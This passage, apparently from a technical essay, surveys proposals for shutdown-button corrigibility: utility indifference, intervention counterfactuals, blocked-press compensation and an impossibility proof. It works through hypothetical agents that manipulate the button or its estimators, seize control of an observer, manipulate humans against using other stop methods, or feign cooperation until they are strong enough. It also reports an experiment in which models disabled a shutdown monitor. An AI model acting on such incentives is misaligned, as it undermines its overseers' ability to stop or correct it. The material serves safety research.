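The post then gives the agent a decision where good judgement is useful. It can accept a bet that pays out on tails, and the winnings count under either goal. An agent that is certain of heads will refuse the bet even when it ought to accept. Suppose the bet costs 0.25 and pays 1 (author's own figures). The fair-coin estimator values it at 0.25, which raises the score for keeping that estimator to 0.75, still only half of what the agent expects from the distorted one. The agent would prefer to keep its judgement intact only if the bet were worth more than 1.

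The post also considers an estimator that predicts the toss almost perfectly but sometimes mistakes tails for heads. Suppose that in 100 tosses it recognises all 50 heads and 48 of the 50 tails. An agent using it would accept the bet only when the estimator predicted tails, and would earn 0.36 per toss from the bet. The agent would also collect an average of 0.04 in unearned compensation, because the estimator predicts heads slightly too often (author's own figures).

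| Choice of estimator | Score without the bet | Score with the bet | Score with the bet and a second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fair-coin estimator | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adopt the one that is certain of heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Adopt the one that mistakes 2 of 50 tails | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The last column includes Armstrong's remedy, a second layer of compensation that applies when the agent changes its estimator. With it, the agent keeps the fair-coin estimator rather than adopting the one that is certain of heads. It still adopts the nearly accurate one, but only because this helps with the bet. Without the bet, the second layer would bring all three scores to 0.5 (author's own calculations).

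### Two versions of the second layer

Armstrong's first version simply cancels any expected change in compensation. Let C be the compensation the agent will receive in future. When an action changes the estimator, the agent receives an extra

E[C | keep the estimator] − E[C | change it]

The current estimator calculates both terms. Almost any action might indirectly change the estimator, so the agent has to include this compensation in the value of every action, weighted by the chance that the action leads to each possible change.

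*Double indifference is better indifference* replaced this version within the same month. Armstrong objected that a new estimator might be much more accurate and that the agent ought to benefit from that. The second layer should therefore cancel only the part of the change that comes from calculating compensation differently. In the replacement, the adjustment for a change subtracts the compensation the agent expects the new estimator to calculate and adds the compensation the current estimator would calculate in the same circumstances, including any better decisions the new one leads to.

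The table compares the two versions when the chance of a press is one half. The honest estimator again gives 6 and 2. The flattering one gives 9 and 1 but doesn't change the results. The better one helps the agent do its work, so UN actually rises to 9 (author's own figures and calculations).

| Choice of estimator | No second layer | First version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the honest estimator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
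| Adopt the flattering one | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt the better one | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

Both versions remove the reward for flattery, but the first also removes half of the reward for real improvement. Suppose the agent must choose between the better estimator and a project that raises UN to 8 without changing its estimator. Under the first version, the project scores 8 and the better estimator 7.5, so the agent picks the project. Under the replacement, it picks the better estimator (author's own calculation).

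The second layer creates a further opportunity, which appears in the 2017 example. Suppose the agent adopts the flattering estimator and later switches back before anyone presses the button. The first switch is assessed with the honest estimator, which predicts no change in the final compensation, so the agent loses nothing. The switch back is assessed with the flattering estimator, which predicts that honest compensation would be lower by 4 after a press, so the agent receives 0.5 × 4 = 2 to make up for this. The agent would end up with its original estimator and an extra 2 points (author's own calculation).

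To prevent this, each second-layer payment must also subtract all the second-layer payments that the agent expects later. The agent then loses 2 on the first switch and gains nothing from the round trip. The definition refers to itself, but Armstrong points out that it isn't circular, since each payment depends only on later ones. One commenter wondered whether a third layer would be needed when one estimator disagrees with another's expectations. Armstrong replied that he wasn't assuming the estimators agree, and that everything would be much simpler if he were.

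The second layer removes only the gains that the current estimator can predict, and that estimator has to make sensible predictions about both its own calculations and those of any possible replacement. Armstrong also left some convergence questions open. The total compensation is finite if, for example, the utilities are bounded and the goal and the estimator can each change only finitely many times.

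### When one layer is enough

Armstrong's main result describes when the agent can do without the second layer. He calls a series of estimators sequentially unbiased if, for every quantity X and every later estimator in the series,

E_now[E_later[X]] = E_now[X]

The current estimator may predict that a later one will differ from it, as long as it can't predict the direction. If the honest value of UN is 6, an estimator that is certain to give 9 fails this test. One that will give 9 or 3 with equal probability, depending on evidence the agent hasn't seen, passes. With US at 2 throughout, the agent's total after a press would be 9 or 3, which averages 6, so the agent gains no compensation by adopting this estimator (author's own example). Looking at the coin also passes, since 10 and 0 average 5.

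The proof works backwards from the change of goal. Suppose there is one such change, and the agent can change its estimator once before it. There are no later second-layer payments to subtract, so the payment for changing the estimator is the compensation that the current estimator would award, minus its forecast of what the new one will award. If the estimators are sequentially unbiased, the two amounts are equal and the payment is zero. The same argument applies to each earlier change of estimator, so every second-layer payment is zero and ordinary compensation already gives the right incentives.

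This result covers only gains from changing the estimator. Taylor's sleeping agent keeps the same estimator, so it meets the condition trivially, but it still scores 8 if the compensation comes from the cases without a press. The result also doesn't give designers a way to get estimators that meet the condition. An agent that can rewrite its estimator could choose a biased one, and the nearly accurate coin predictor shows that a biased estimator can be useful for legitimate reasons (author's own inference).

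### Paying before the estimator can change

A more recent proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), relies on timing instead of a second layer. It rewards an agent for each action according to the action's predicted value under the agent's original goal. The agent receives the reward after selecting the action but before carrying it out, and it cares only about this immediate reward.

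If such an agent chose to install a flattering estimator, its current estimator would score that choice. The flattering one could raise only later rewards, to which the agent gives no weight. In the earlier example, the agent would receive 6 for the switch, the same as for leaving the estimator alone (author's own application). Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal or with the way its rewards are calculated, even if training has led it to care about the reward itself. The proof assumes that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action.

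In practice, a separate part of the system, called a critic, would learn to make the predictions. A critic trained for accuracy could gain by steering the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests making two critics compete so that neither benefits from this.

Hudson also tested the proposal on three language models. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when their instructions gave them the modified goal. The experiments measured whether the models avoided shutdown, so they don't directly show whether an agent would tamper with its estimator.

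## Intervening on the button signal, and the deal that exploits it

Even an honest estimator gives the agent a reason to build the arm if the designers use it to average over the wrong tosses. The simplest version of the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested ranks first actions by

E[UN | do(no press); a1]

### Setting the signal

As noted earlier, watching the toss and building the arm both score 5 on this measure. The arm still comes down on the button after tails, but the intervention sets the signal to "no press" anyway, so tails stays in the average:

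E[UN | do(no press); arm] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the arm uses up resources worth 4 under UN, building it scores 1 and the agent just watches.

Intervening on the signal also gives the right result in the more dangerous cases. Committing to wreck a building after tails scores −20. The agent whose best discovery would horrify its programmers scores 19 whether or not it changes them (author's own calculations). Unlike the conditional expectation, the expectation under intervention is defined even when a press is certain, because the agent needs only a causal model of what would happen if the signal were different.

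US doesn't appear in this ranking, however, so the agent still has no reason to build machines that obey the button.

### So8res's utility function

In the 2014 thread, So8res proposed a function that uses interventions and also gives US some weight:

U = UN + E[US | do(press)], if o is not in Press

U = US + E[UN | do(no press)], if o is in Press

He thought it seemed to meet all the requirements in *Corrigibility*. It does help with subagents. If making the construction machines obey the button raises US by 8 after a press, both lines rise by 8, so the agent will give up almost 8 units of UN to make them obey (author's own calculation).

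But the function still rewards the arm because of the beliefs the agent uses to calculate the added terms. So8res explained later in the thread that the agent takes its model of the world from before the observation, sets the signal in that model, and works out what follows. Heads and tails were equally likely before the toss, so the agent puts E[UN | do(no press)] at 5 even after it has seen tails.

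The table shows the agent's totals when nothing but the arm presses the button. It leaves out the US part, which is the same in every row if shutdown always earns the same amount (author's own calculation).

| Result | Agent watches | Agent builds the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, no press | 0 | does not occur |
| Tails, press | does not occur | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 7.5 |

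The agent would give up almost 2.5 units of UN to have the arm. The simple objective gives a different result because it sets the signal to "no press" in every toss. Under So8res's function, the agent uses real probabilities to calculate how often each line applies, and the intervention affects only the amounts added. With the arm in place, the first line applies only after heads, so every heads counts for its full 10 and every tails is replaced by the average. An agent profits in the same way from any compensation fixed at the average.

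The gain can disappear or double when US also varies. In Taylor's example with paperclips and staples, more resources raise UN and US equally, so the agent scores 11 however it times its presses. Suppose instead that heads is worth 10 under UN and 0 under US, and tails is the reverse. The agent then scores 10 on average if it watches without a press, but 10 + 5 = 15 after either result if it has the arm (author's own calculations).

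So8res had presented his function as a tidier form of lackofcheese's fixed share, and lackofcheese called it more elegant. But the two differ on this point, because the fixed share uses the actual observation, so the UN part is worth 0 after tails with or without a press. So8res had just agreed that an observation should be worth the same whether or not it counts as a press, but his function makes tails worth 5 in one case and 0 in the other. Nobody in the thread mentioned the difference.

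He also sketched a version for longer sequences, in which each correction accounts for everything the agent observed earlier and intervenes only on the latest observation. If the agent sees the coin one step before the arm moves, the correction after tails is 0 and the arm scores 5. If the agent looks away until the arm has moved, the coin and the press arrive in the same observation, and the arm scores 7.5 again. So the agent would give up some score to look away (author's own inference).

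So8res himself worried that the function depended on one particular agent's expectations, which he called "weird/brittle". A second agent maximising the same function using the first agent's expectations would probably look for places where those expectations were known to be wrong.

### Pay 1 now, receive 2 if the button stays unpressed

In the same thread, Armstrong found another weakness, which doesn't involve coins or arms. Someone can exploit the agent by offering it a bad bet, without threatening it. He called this "Benja's blackmail", after Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, though he added that it probably needed a better word.

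The agent is certain to observe a press, its second action makes no difference, and UN is 0 unless it accepts the deal. The deal lowers UN by 1 now and raises it by 2 later if there is no press. Since there will be a press, accepting leaves UN at -1.

Armstrong asked what it would mean for the agent to suppose that its observation isn't in Press, the list of observations that count as a press. Perhaps whoever wrote the list left that observation out, in which case the agent would still observe the same thing. If the deal pays out when the agent observes something else, the agent expects no payment, values the deal at −1 and refuses. But if the deal pays out when the observation isn't on the list, the agent values it at −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts.

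So8res agreed and made the intervention more precise. He split the observation into P, a signal that reads either "press" or "no press", and R, which is everything else. The intervention changes only P. (As typed, one condition in his revised formula tests R. He must mean P.)

Suppose R covers everything physical that the agent can observe, including the humans' hands on the button. The hands are a cause of the signal, so changing the signal doesn't change them. When the agent sets P to "no press", it still expects to see the humans press the button. The agent then sees the two versions of the deal as quite different.

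| The deal pays 2 if | What the agent expects under do(P = no press) | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The humans leave the button alone | They press it, so no payment | −1 | Refuses |
| P reads "no press" | A payment | 1 | Accepts |

In reality the signal matches what the humans do, so both versions pay out in the same cases. If the chance of a press were 90% instead of 100%, each would be worth −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8. The compensation in *Corrigibility* considers only cases without a press, so it would make the agent value both at 1. The intervention therefore protects the agent from one of the two bad bets (author's own calculation).

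Even that protection is incomplete under So8res's function. With a 60% chance of a press, the version of the deal that depends on the humans is worth −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average. The agent gets 1 in the 40% of cases without a press and a correction of −0.2 in the rest, so it scores the deal at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28 and accepts. It accepts whenever the chance of a press is below about 71%, although the deal loses on average above 50%. The simple objective, E[UN | do(no press); a1], values this version correctly (author's own calculation).

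The deal that depends on P has no such limit. So8res says the agent really cares about a world where the humans press the button but P reads "no press", so anyone can exploit it by promising great things in that world. If P is certain to read "press", someone who promises 1,000 units will never have to deliver them, and the agent would pay almost 1,000 for the promise (author's own figures).

### Why the repair is hard

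So8res suggested stopping P from influencing anything else in the agent's causal model. The agent would then act as if nobody could observe P or base a payment on it. He thought this would be really difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

One difficulty is that the agent has to shut down when P reads "press", so anyone who can see whether it is still running can work out what P read. Suppose a deal pays 2 if the agent is still pursuing UN tomorrow. Under do(P = no press), the agent expects to keep pursuing UN, so it values the deal at 1 and accepts. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the agent believe that nobody can react to what it does, which would leave it badly equipped to deal with people.

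Karl's per-observation formula does better on the original deal. It takes the press as given, so the agent values the deal at −1 whether the payment depends on the humans or on P. But Karl's agent chooses its first action as if it would keep pursuing UN after a press, so it too would accept a deal that pays out if it is still pursuing UN tomorrow (author's own inference).

Armstrong wondered whether the agent could recognise such offers by the fact that they exist only because of how its algorithm works. He thought a rule against all such deals would be too rigid and suggested a probabilistic version, but didn't specify one. A customer who hires the agent because its algorithm is reliable is also offering a deal that depends on the algorithm (author's own example).

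### Stable actions with interventions

In the form that Olah and Taylor proposed, the rule for stable actions uses interventions instead of conditional expectations. The agent scores each action a by

(1 − q) × E[UN | do(no press); a] + q × E[US | do(press); a]

As before, q must equal the real chance of a button press given the action the agent chooses. Arbital explains that cutting the button off from its causes is meant to show the agent that it gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid.

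It has that effect in the earlier example, where a strike is 99% likely and worth −100 under both UN and US. Leaving the button alone, pressing it only after a strike, and pressing it only after a miss now all score −99 for any q, so the agent no longer switches between commitments. Launching the probe that halves the chance of a strike scores −50, so the agent launches it (author's own calculation).

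The rule can still produce strange behaviour. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives a game with four actions. The last column is the author's own calculation.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Worth if no press | Worth if press | Score if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
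| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

If the agent expects no press, it prefers to make 10 paperclips, which leads to a press. If it expects a press, it prefers to shut down at once, which leaves the button unpressed. The only stable choice is to do each half the time. The agent then neither presses nor destroys the button, as intended. But it earns 0 every time, because it shuts down when there is no press and makes paperclips when there is one (author's own observation).

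### Signs that a press is coming

A comment on the same post describes a second game, in which a fair coin decides whether somebody will press the button, with heads leading to a press. The agent sees how the coin lands and then makes either a paperclip, which has value only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which has value only if it isn't. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

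Suppose the useful paperclip is worth 2 and the useful staple 1 (author's own figures). The chance of a press is 0.5 whatever the agent does. Once the agent sets the button by an intervention, the coin no longer provides information about the button. Always making a paperclip then scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, while following the coin appears to match the button only half the time and scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. So the agent makes a paperclip even after tails, when the paperclip is certain to be worthless. It actually earns 1 on average, but would have earned 1.5 by following the coin.

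One reader saw nothing wrong with this, because the coin matters only through the button and the designers wanted the agent to ignore effects through the button. The commenter replied that the agent should respond to signs of a press without trying to influence the press. If the agent sees humans reaching for the button, it could infer that its goal is probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown before it does more damage.

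*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent with a similar blind spot. It ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the press. It makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but if somebody leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid standing on it.

The designers could try updating q as evidence comes in. A commenter on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* liked this idea because the agent would put more effort into checking the button when a shutdown seemed imminent, but warned that the agent might want to rewrite itself to keep q fixed. This would happen in the coin game. After tails, an agent that updates would set q to 0 and correctly make a staple. But before the toss, it still scores following the coin at 0.75 and always making a paperclip at 1, so it would prefer to commit itself to making paperclips (author's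 own calculation).

As of its last update in July 2016, Arbital's article left open how an agent using the do(...) rule would behave. The "current suspicion" was that the agent might misbehave by giving the actual world a probability at or near zero, because it could no longer account for the button's correlations with other things.

Suppose, for example, that humans reach for the button 10% of the time and the signal always matches what they do. The agent uses q = 0.1 but treats the signal as independent of whether they reach for the button (author's own figures).

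| Humans reach for the button | Signal | Real probability | Weight the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Press | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No press | 0 | 0.09 |
| No | Press | 0 | 0.09 |
| No | No press | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The agent gives 18% of the weight to combinations that never occur and gives a real press a tenth of its proper weight. If humans reached for the button only once in 1,000 times, a real press would get a weight of one in a million. An agent that ranks its actions by E[UN | do(no press); a1] alone gives a real press no weight.

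## A button that rarely fails, and the bets it leads to

An agent that ranks its actions by E[UN | do(no press); a1] has to imagine that something overrides the button. In Armstrong's own version of utility indifference, a rare random event that the agent can't influence can actually block a press, and the agent then carries on as before. The designers calculate the compensation from these blocked presses.

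A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* described the setup using a coin flip. After the button is pressed, someone flips a coin that lands heads one time in a billion. The agent changes its goal only if the coin lands tails, but it plans as if the coin will land heads.

### Compensation from blocked presses

*AI indifference through utility manipulation* illustrates the idea with an agent that may try to seize power while a human observer is ready to set off explosives. If the agent leaves the observer alone, its plan has a 1% chance of failing for other reasons. If it takes control of the observer first, the extra complication raises that chance to 2%.

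Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent, a failure or an explosion is worth 0, and the explosives work 999 times in 1,000 (author's own figures). Leaving the observer alone is then worth 0.99 × 0.001 × 100, or about 0.1, while taking control is worth 98. If compensation makes an explosion worth as much as a success, leaving the observer alone is worth 99, so the agent does that, even though the explosives will almost certainly destroy it.

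In a case this simple, the designers could use explosives that always work. In general, though, they would then have to specify what the agent would have achieved without explosives, which Armstrong considered a complex requirement. If the explosives occasionally fail, the designers can instead use the real cases in which the agent survives. Armstrong's 2010 report proves that the agent's decisions before the random event don't depend on how likely a failure is, so the designers can make failures as rare as they like, as long as they remain possible.

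Armstrong first matched the average value of all worlds with an explosion to the average value of all worlds without one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could upset this balance. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two without an explosion are worth 2 and 0, and the two with an explosion are each worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the compensation adds 1 to each world with an explosion. If the agent then rules out one world of each kind, it may be left with 2 for no explosion and 1 for an explosion, which gives it a reason to prevent the explosion. Armstrong therefore compared only worlds that share the same history up to the random event.

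In 2014 Fallenstein put a version of this into the three-step model:

U = UN, if nobody presses the button or the random event blocks the press

U = US + E[UN | press, blocked; a1] − E[US | press, not blocked; a1], if the press takes effect

The original compensation uses the average UN over the cases without a press. This one uses the average over the cases in which somebody presses the button and it fails. With p for the probability of a press, the US terms cancel as before and leave

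E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[UN | no press; a1] + p × E[UN | press, blocked; a1]

### Why the arm gains nothing

In the coin example, suppose that one press in a million fails and that the programmers press at random in a fifth of cases. With the arm in place, 60 of 100 tosses end in a press, and 10 of those are heads. Failures are independent of the coin, so the share of heads is the same among failed presses, and UN averages 100/60 over them. Building the arm scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100/60 = 5, the same as watching (author's own calculation).

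The agent in effect averages over the cases in which the random event occurs. These are a random sample of all cases, and the arm can't affect which tosses are in the sample.

Armstrong gave this version in 2016 as his answer to Taylor's sleeping agent, whose sub-agent presses the button when it has 5 resources or fewer. The sub-agent makes 8 paperclips on average in the half of cases without a press, and 3 in the other half if the press is blocked. With the compensation set at 3, the plan scores

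½ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5.5

This is no better than never pressing the button.

Taylor then rewrote Armstrong's formula and found that the sleeping agent maximises E[UN | blocked; a1]. Because nothing causes the random event, conditioning on it gives the same result as setting it by intervention. The agent behaves almost like one that uses do(no press), except that it acts as if a press would fail, while the other agent acts as if something would prevent the press.

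Karl's formula needs a value for carrying on after a press. The rare button failures also make this value meaningful, because Armstrong's agent does carry on when the button fails (author's own observation).

### If the agent can influence the failure

Fallenstein agreed that this version seemed immune to managing the news as long as the agent can't influence the random event, but wasn't sure whether anyone could prove it. For gambles like the coin toss, a short argument proves it. If the random event stays independent of the coin whatever the agent does, heads is as common among the blocked cases as among all cases, so no device for pressing the button can change the average (author's own derivation).

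The immunity disappears if the agent can influence the event. In Fallenstein's example, the agent makes sure that somebody presses the button and builds a device that blocks the press only if the agent wins a lottery. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain to win.

The agent needs little influence over the button to raise its score. Suppose a press is certain, and the agent can make the button fail 3 times in 1,000 after heads and once in 1,000 after tails. Three quarters of the failures then follow heads, and the agent scores 7.5 instead of 5. It would score the same if both failure rates were a million times lower, because the score depends only on their ratio (author's own calculation). Making failures rarer therefore doesn't protect the designers against an agent that can affect them slightly. This is also a good reason to prefer a quantum measurement, as Armstrong does, since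 an agent might find a way to affect a loose wire or an ordinary coin.

In their definitions, Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise require events to be unriggable when an agent's reward depends on several of them. They cite Fallenstein on what goes wrong otherwise.

### Bets the agent should refuse

Even with a random event that nobody can influence, the agent plans as if its presses will fail, though they almost always work. The 2010 discussion left open what bets such an agent would accept. Fallenstein answered that it would accept clearly bad ones.

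Fallenstein imagined the agent offering a businessperson a bet. The agent will make sure somebody presses its button. If the press takes effect, the agent will hand over everything it owns, and if the random event blocks the press, the businessperson will pay the agent ten times as much. The businessperson knows a failure is almost impossible, agrees at once and takes all the agent's money.

Suppose the agent's assets are worth 10 under UN and one press in a million fails (author's own figures). The deal is really worth about −10, but the agent values it at 100. The agent also has a reason to keep its promise to get the button pressed, because without a press it would use the real probability of the random event and see that the bet is bad. So the bet brings back an incentive to cause a press, which the compensation was supposed to remove (author's own inference).

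Armstrong and O'Rourke explain why adjusting an agent's utility can have the same effect as giving it a false belief. Suppose one agent is certain a coin will land tails, and another knows the coin is fair but gets the same reward on heads whatever it bets. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it thinks it can't lose and the second because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

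They prove that this holds for any unriggable event Z. If the agent receives a constant c whenever Z happens and a reward R otherwise, its expected reward is

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z]

Neither P(Z) nor c depends on what the agent does, so the agent ranks its policies by E[R | not Z] alone, as it would if it believed Z was impossible. For Armstrong's agent, Z corresponds to a button press taking effect.

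A bet can depend on whether someone presses the button or on whether the agent changes its goal. Suppose a press is 90% likely, and a bet loses 1 if someone presses the button and gains 0.01 otherwise. Its true expected value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.01 = −0.899. The table compares this bet with one with the same stakes that depends on whether the agent switches from UN to US. One press in a million fails in Armstrong's version and none in the original (author's own calculation).

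| The bet costs 1 if | Real value | Value with the original compensation | Value with compensation from blocked presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody presses the button | −0.899 | 0.01 | −0.899 |
| The agent switches to US | −0.899 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent with the original compensation accepts both bets because it considers only cases without a press. Armstrong's agent refuses the bet on the press because it assigns a high probability to a press and counts the loss. It accepts the bet on the switch because it plans as if it will never switch. It would still value that bet at 0.01 if the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 1.

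A participant in the 2016 exchange about the sleeping agent acknowledged this weakness, writing that the agent would bet "at any odds" against ever becoming a US-maximiser because a pure UN-maximiser would do the same. The comparison fits an agent whose goal can never change, but Armstrong's agent will almost certainly change its goal after the button is pressed, and it wins the bet only if that doesn't happen.

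An agent that manages the news interferes with the button, and sometimes with the people who press it, while an agent that accepts bad bets mostly loses its own resources to anyone with accurate beliefs. The designers may prefer the bad bets, but Fallenstein's businessperson shows that the two problems can occur together.

### Taylor's three-sided die

In May 2016 Taylor described a design that uses a rare event for each position of the button. Before anyone can press the button, an invisible three-sided die is rolled, with a tiny probability ε of landing on a and the same probability of landing on b. If it lands on a, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, and if it lands on b, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die.

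With a weight w between 0 and 1, its utility is

U = w × UN, if the die lands on a

U = (1 − w) × US, if the die lands on b

U = 0, if the die lands on the third side

Its expected utility is therefore

ε × (w × E[UN | do(no press); a] + (1 − w) × E[US | do(press); a])

so the die turns the imagined interventions into real events. A weight close to 1 gives a form of utility indifference. A weight equal to the real chance of no press gives the rule that Olah and Taylor had proposed for stable actions.

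The agent responds properly to the button even though the die almost never matters. If it sees an unpressed button, it knows that the die can't have landed on b, so it can gain utility only from UN, and if it sees a press, it can gain utility only from US. It gains nothing by pressing or guarding the button, because in every case where it can gain utility, a mechanism overrides whatever anybody does to the button.

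In the coin example with w = 0.5 and a shutdown worth 1, watching and building the arm both score ε × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 3ε. If the arm uses up resources worth 4, building it scores ε (author's own calculation). Taylor also expected the agent to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it had seen the button, because it would then know which goal to pursue.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later gave a more general form, which they call a causal counterfactual. They replace the two sides of the die with any pair of unriggable events, provided that:

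- one event can happen only when the button is sure to end up pressed whatever the agent does, and the other only when it is sure to stay unpressed;
- each event is statistically independent of the reward attached to it;
- the agent can never rule out both events.

Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to somebody without one. Staff check the age of 1% of visitors at random, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. The robot gives everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per visitor. If it gave wristbands only to people who look old enough, it would earn about 0.5.

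The designers can fix this by counting a drink only if staff checked that visitor, and by basing the reward on the visitor's real age. The staff's random checks serve the same purpose as the die. Under these rules, an extra wristband earns the robot nothing, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

Taylor thought the design with the die failed because of two problems, one of which was again bad bets. Humans who try to press the button almost always succeed, but the agent cares only about the cases in which a mechanism overrides them. In those cases, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on what the humans tried to do.

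Suppose humans reach for the button half the time, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 1 if the button ends up in a position they didn't intend and costs 0.9 otherwise. The money counts equally under UN and US. In the cases the agent cares about, the button ends up in the unintended position half the time, so the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 and accepts. Because the button rarely fails, the bet actually loses almost 0.9 on average (author's own calculation).

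### When humans have other ways to stop the agent

The other problem, which Taylor credited to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If humans press the button and nothing happens, they will probably try another way to stop the agent, such as bombs. The agent judges its actions by cases in which the button fails, so it expects the bombs and has a reason to prevent humans from using them, for example by psychological manipulation.

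Suppose there is a 30% chance that humans will press the button (author's own figures). The agent's work is worth 10 if they leave it alone and 0 if they bomb it. By giving up one unit of UN, the agent can manipulate them so that they never use bombs, although they remain just as likely to press the button. In Armstrong's version, the agent scores the two options as follows:

- Leave the humans alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
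- Manipulate them: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 9

So the agent manipulates the humans, and would give up as much as 3 units to do so. The original compensation doesn't create this incentive, because nobody has any reason to use bombs when the button isn't pressed. An agent with that compensation scores leaving the humans alone at 10 and manipulating them at 9. By making the compensation depend on failed presses, Armstrong removes the agent's reason to build the arm but gives it a reason to prepare for what humans do after a failure (author's own calculation).

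The manipulation would matter most if the agent's makers needed those other methods for reasons unrelated to the rare event, such as discovering that the button was badly designed. The agent would already have weakened their ability to stop it (author's own inference).

Taylor considered telling the humans not to use bombs if the button failed, but called this brittle and unrealistic. Even if the humans complied 95% of the time, leaving them alone would score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.85, so the agent would still give up almost 0.15 to guarantee the full 10 (author's own calculation).

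A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* had raised a similar problem in 2010. An agent indifferent to the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might phone the power plant or press a button the agent didn't know about. The commenter expected the agent to seem entirely cooperative until it was strong enough to survive anything humans could do. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference to the outcome. He suggested that the agent might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give humans some time. He also said that explosives weren't an ideal example.

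Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring almost everything that is likely to happen, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to what humans intend and do. Taylor thought a solution without any intervention, real or imagined, would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

### Tegmark's question about other utility functions

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the bad consequences were specific to the formula in *Corrigibility*, which adds a correction to US, or would follow from every U that makes an agent maximise UN before a press and US afterwards. There are many other ways to combine two utility functions.

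Fallenstein replied that the answer is either trivial or depends on what the question means. In the three-step model, the agent's behaviour consists of its first action, a1, and its response, a2, to each possible observation. In *Corrigibility*, the agent in effect ranks a1 by E[UN | no press; a1] and chooses a2 by US or UN. Apart from ties, these rules determine everything it does. Any utility function that produces this behaviour, however it combines UN and US, therefore produces an agent that builds the arm, so no proof about non-linear formulas is needed.

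Fallenstein considered the rule for a2 the only reasonable one, but the rule for a1 is just one interpretation of "maximise UN before a press". If the designers reject that interpretation, they have to say what they want instead. Fallenstein called that a philosophical question, which a theorem can't settle.

So the result covers the original compensation and anything else that chooses a1 in the same way. It doesn't cover Karl's formula, the fixed weights that leave some weight on a press, the interventions, or Armstrong's blocked presses, which all rank first actions differently. Fallenstein mentioned Armstrong's version as an alternative that avoids the lottery problem but has other undesirable consequences.

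### Weak indifference and sane pure bets

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proved a broader result by starting from an agent's preferences instead of a formula. It uses two conditions, which apply to any event that the designers want the agent to be indifferent to, such as a press:

- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected UN than action B given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A to B.
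- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely, and A has a higher expected UN overall, the agent prefers A to B.

An agent that violates weak indifference will accept less UN whether or not the event happens, just to make the event more or less likely. An agent that violates the condition on bets will turn down a better option even though its choice doesn't affect the event.

Audere's proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a letter to either country, placing a bet on either side. The courier tries to persuade the king he visits to surrender, so his destination affects who wins. He also charges a small fee to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

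A commenter restated the story in terms of shutdown. Visiting Northland stands for behaviour that looks dangerous and probably leads to a press, and visiting Southland for behaviour that reassures people. Betting on no press could mean building factories that would be expensive to wind down, while betting on a press could mean doing cautious work that is easy to interrupt. The table uses Audere's numbers with these labels.

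| Action | Chance of a press | UN without a press | UN with a press | Expected UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm people, bet on no press | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Alarm people, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassure people, bet on a press | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reassure people, bet on no press | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the agent alarms people, a press is 90% likely whichever bet it makes, so the condition on bets requires it to prefer betting on a press, which is worth 0.8, to betting on no press, which is worth 0.1. But with a bet on a press, reassuring people is better than alarming them by 0.1 whether or not the button is pressed, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer reassuring them. If it reassures people, a press is unlikely, so the condition on bets requires it to prefer betting on no press. With that bet, alarming people is better than reassuring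 them by 0.1 whether or not the button is pressed, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer alarming them, which makes its preferences a cycle.

The agent would have to prefer each action to the one before it, and the first to the last. No agent with consistent preferences can do this, so none can meet both conditions in every situation. Audere adds that a similar set of four actions exists for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

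### Which condition each repair gives up

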